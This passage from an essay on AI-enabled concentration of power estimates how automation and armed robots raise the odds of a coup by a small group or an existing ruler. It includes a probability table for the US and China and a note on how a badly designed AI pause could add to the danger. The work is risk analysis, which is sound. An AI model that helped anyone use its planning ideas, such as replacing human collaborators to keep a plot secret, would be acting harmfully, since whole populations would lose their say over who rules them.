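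Levers also make more difference to a small group whose AI is only moderately capable, because the group's chance of success starts low. If that chance starts at 2% and levers triple while the rules on who commands them stay the same, it rises to nearly 6%. If better rules also halve the odds of success, it rises only to 3%. These figures may understate the effect, because a plot becomes much easier to keep secret when machines replace the last few hundred people whose help it needs. The chance of success could therefore rise slowly for years and then suddenly.

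*Is it ethical to work on general purpose robots* describes how this might happen without superintelligence. Robots that could learn building work on the spot and make more of themselves would let a small group manufacture millions, arm them and force a population to obey. One reply was that this depends on the group already having a lot of power. Another commenter agreed, but thought the most likely users were people who are already rich and powerful rather than rogue groups, which makes the danger look worse. This commenter argued that robots would remove the two things that have made ordinary people hard to ignore, which are rulers' need for soldiers and employers' need for workers.

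Under the formula, an existing ruler starts with a higher chance of success than a rogue group, and he already commands the machines. The defences that matter against him are legal limits on his orders. These cost little, but he may be able to remove them.

Taylor's estimates for extreme concentration of power show where automation would enter. She multiplies the chance that one country gains a decisive lead through AI by the chance that a tiny group then takes control of that country. She puts the second chance at about 50% for China at any date. For the United States, her estimate falls from 22% if advanced AI arrives in 2027 to 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045, because slower takeoff and better preparation make a coup harder.

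| Arrival | Through the United States | Through China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% × 22% = 19% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 24% |
| 2035 | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 35% × 7% = 2.5% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 27.5% |

The fall in the American column depends on preparation outpacing whatever automation does to the army. If machines had replaced most American soldiers by 2045 and left the chance of a coup at 22%, that column would be 7.7% instead of 2.5%, and the total would be about 33%. This change is much larger than most published estimates allow for, and it would require growth only in the number of armed robots, not factory robots.

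A badly designed pause could add to the same danger. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security might push AI work from civilian companies into the military, reducing openness and raising the risk of AI-assisted coups. Armies would then keep acquiring the machines a plotter needs, while the civilian research that might have made those machines safer had stopped.
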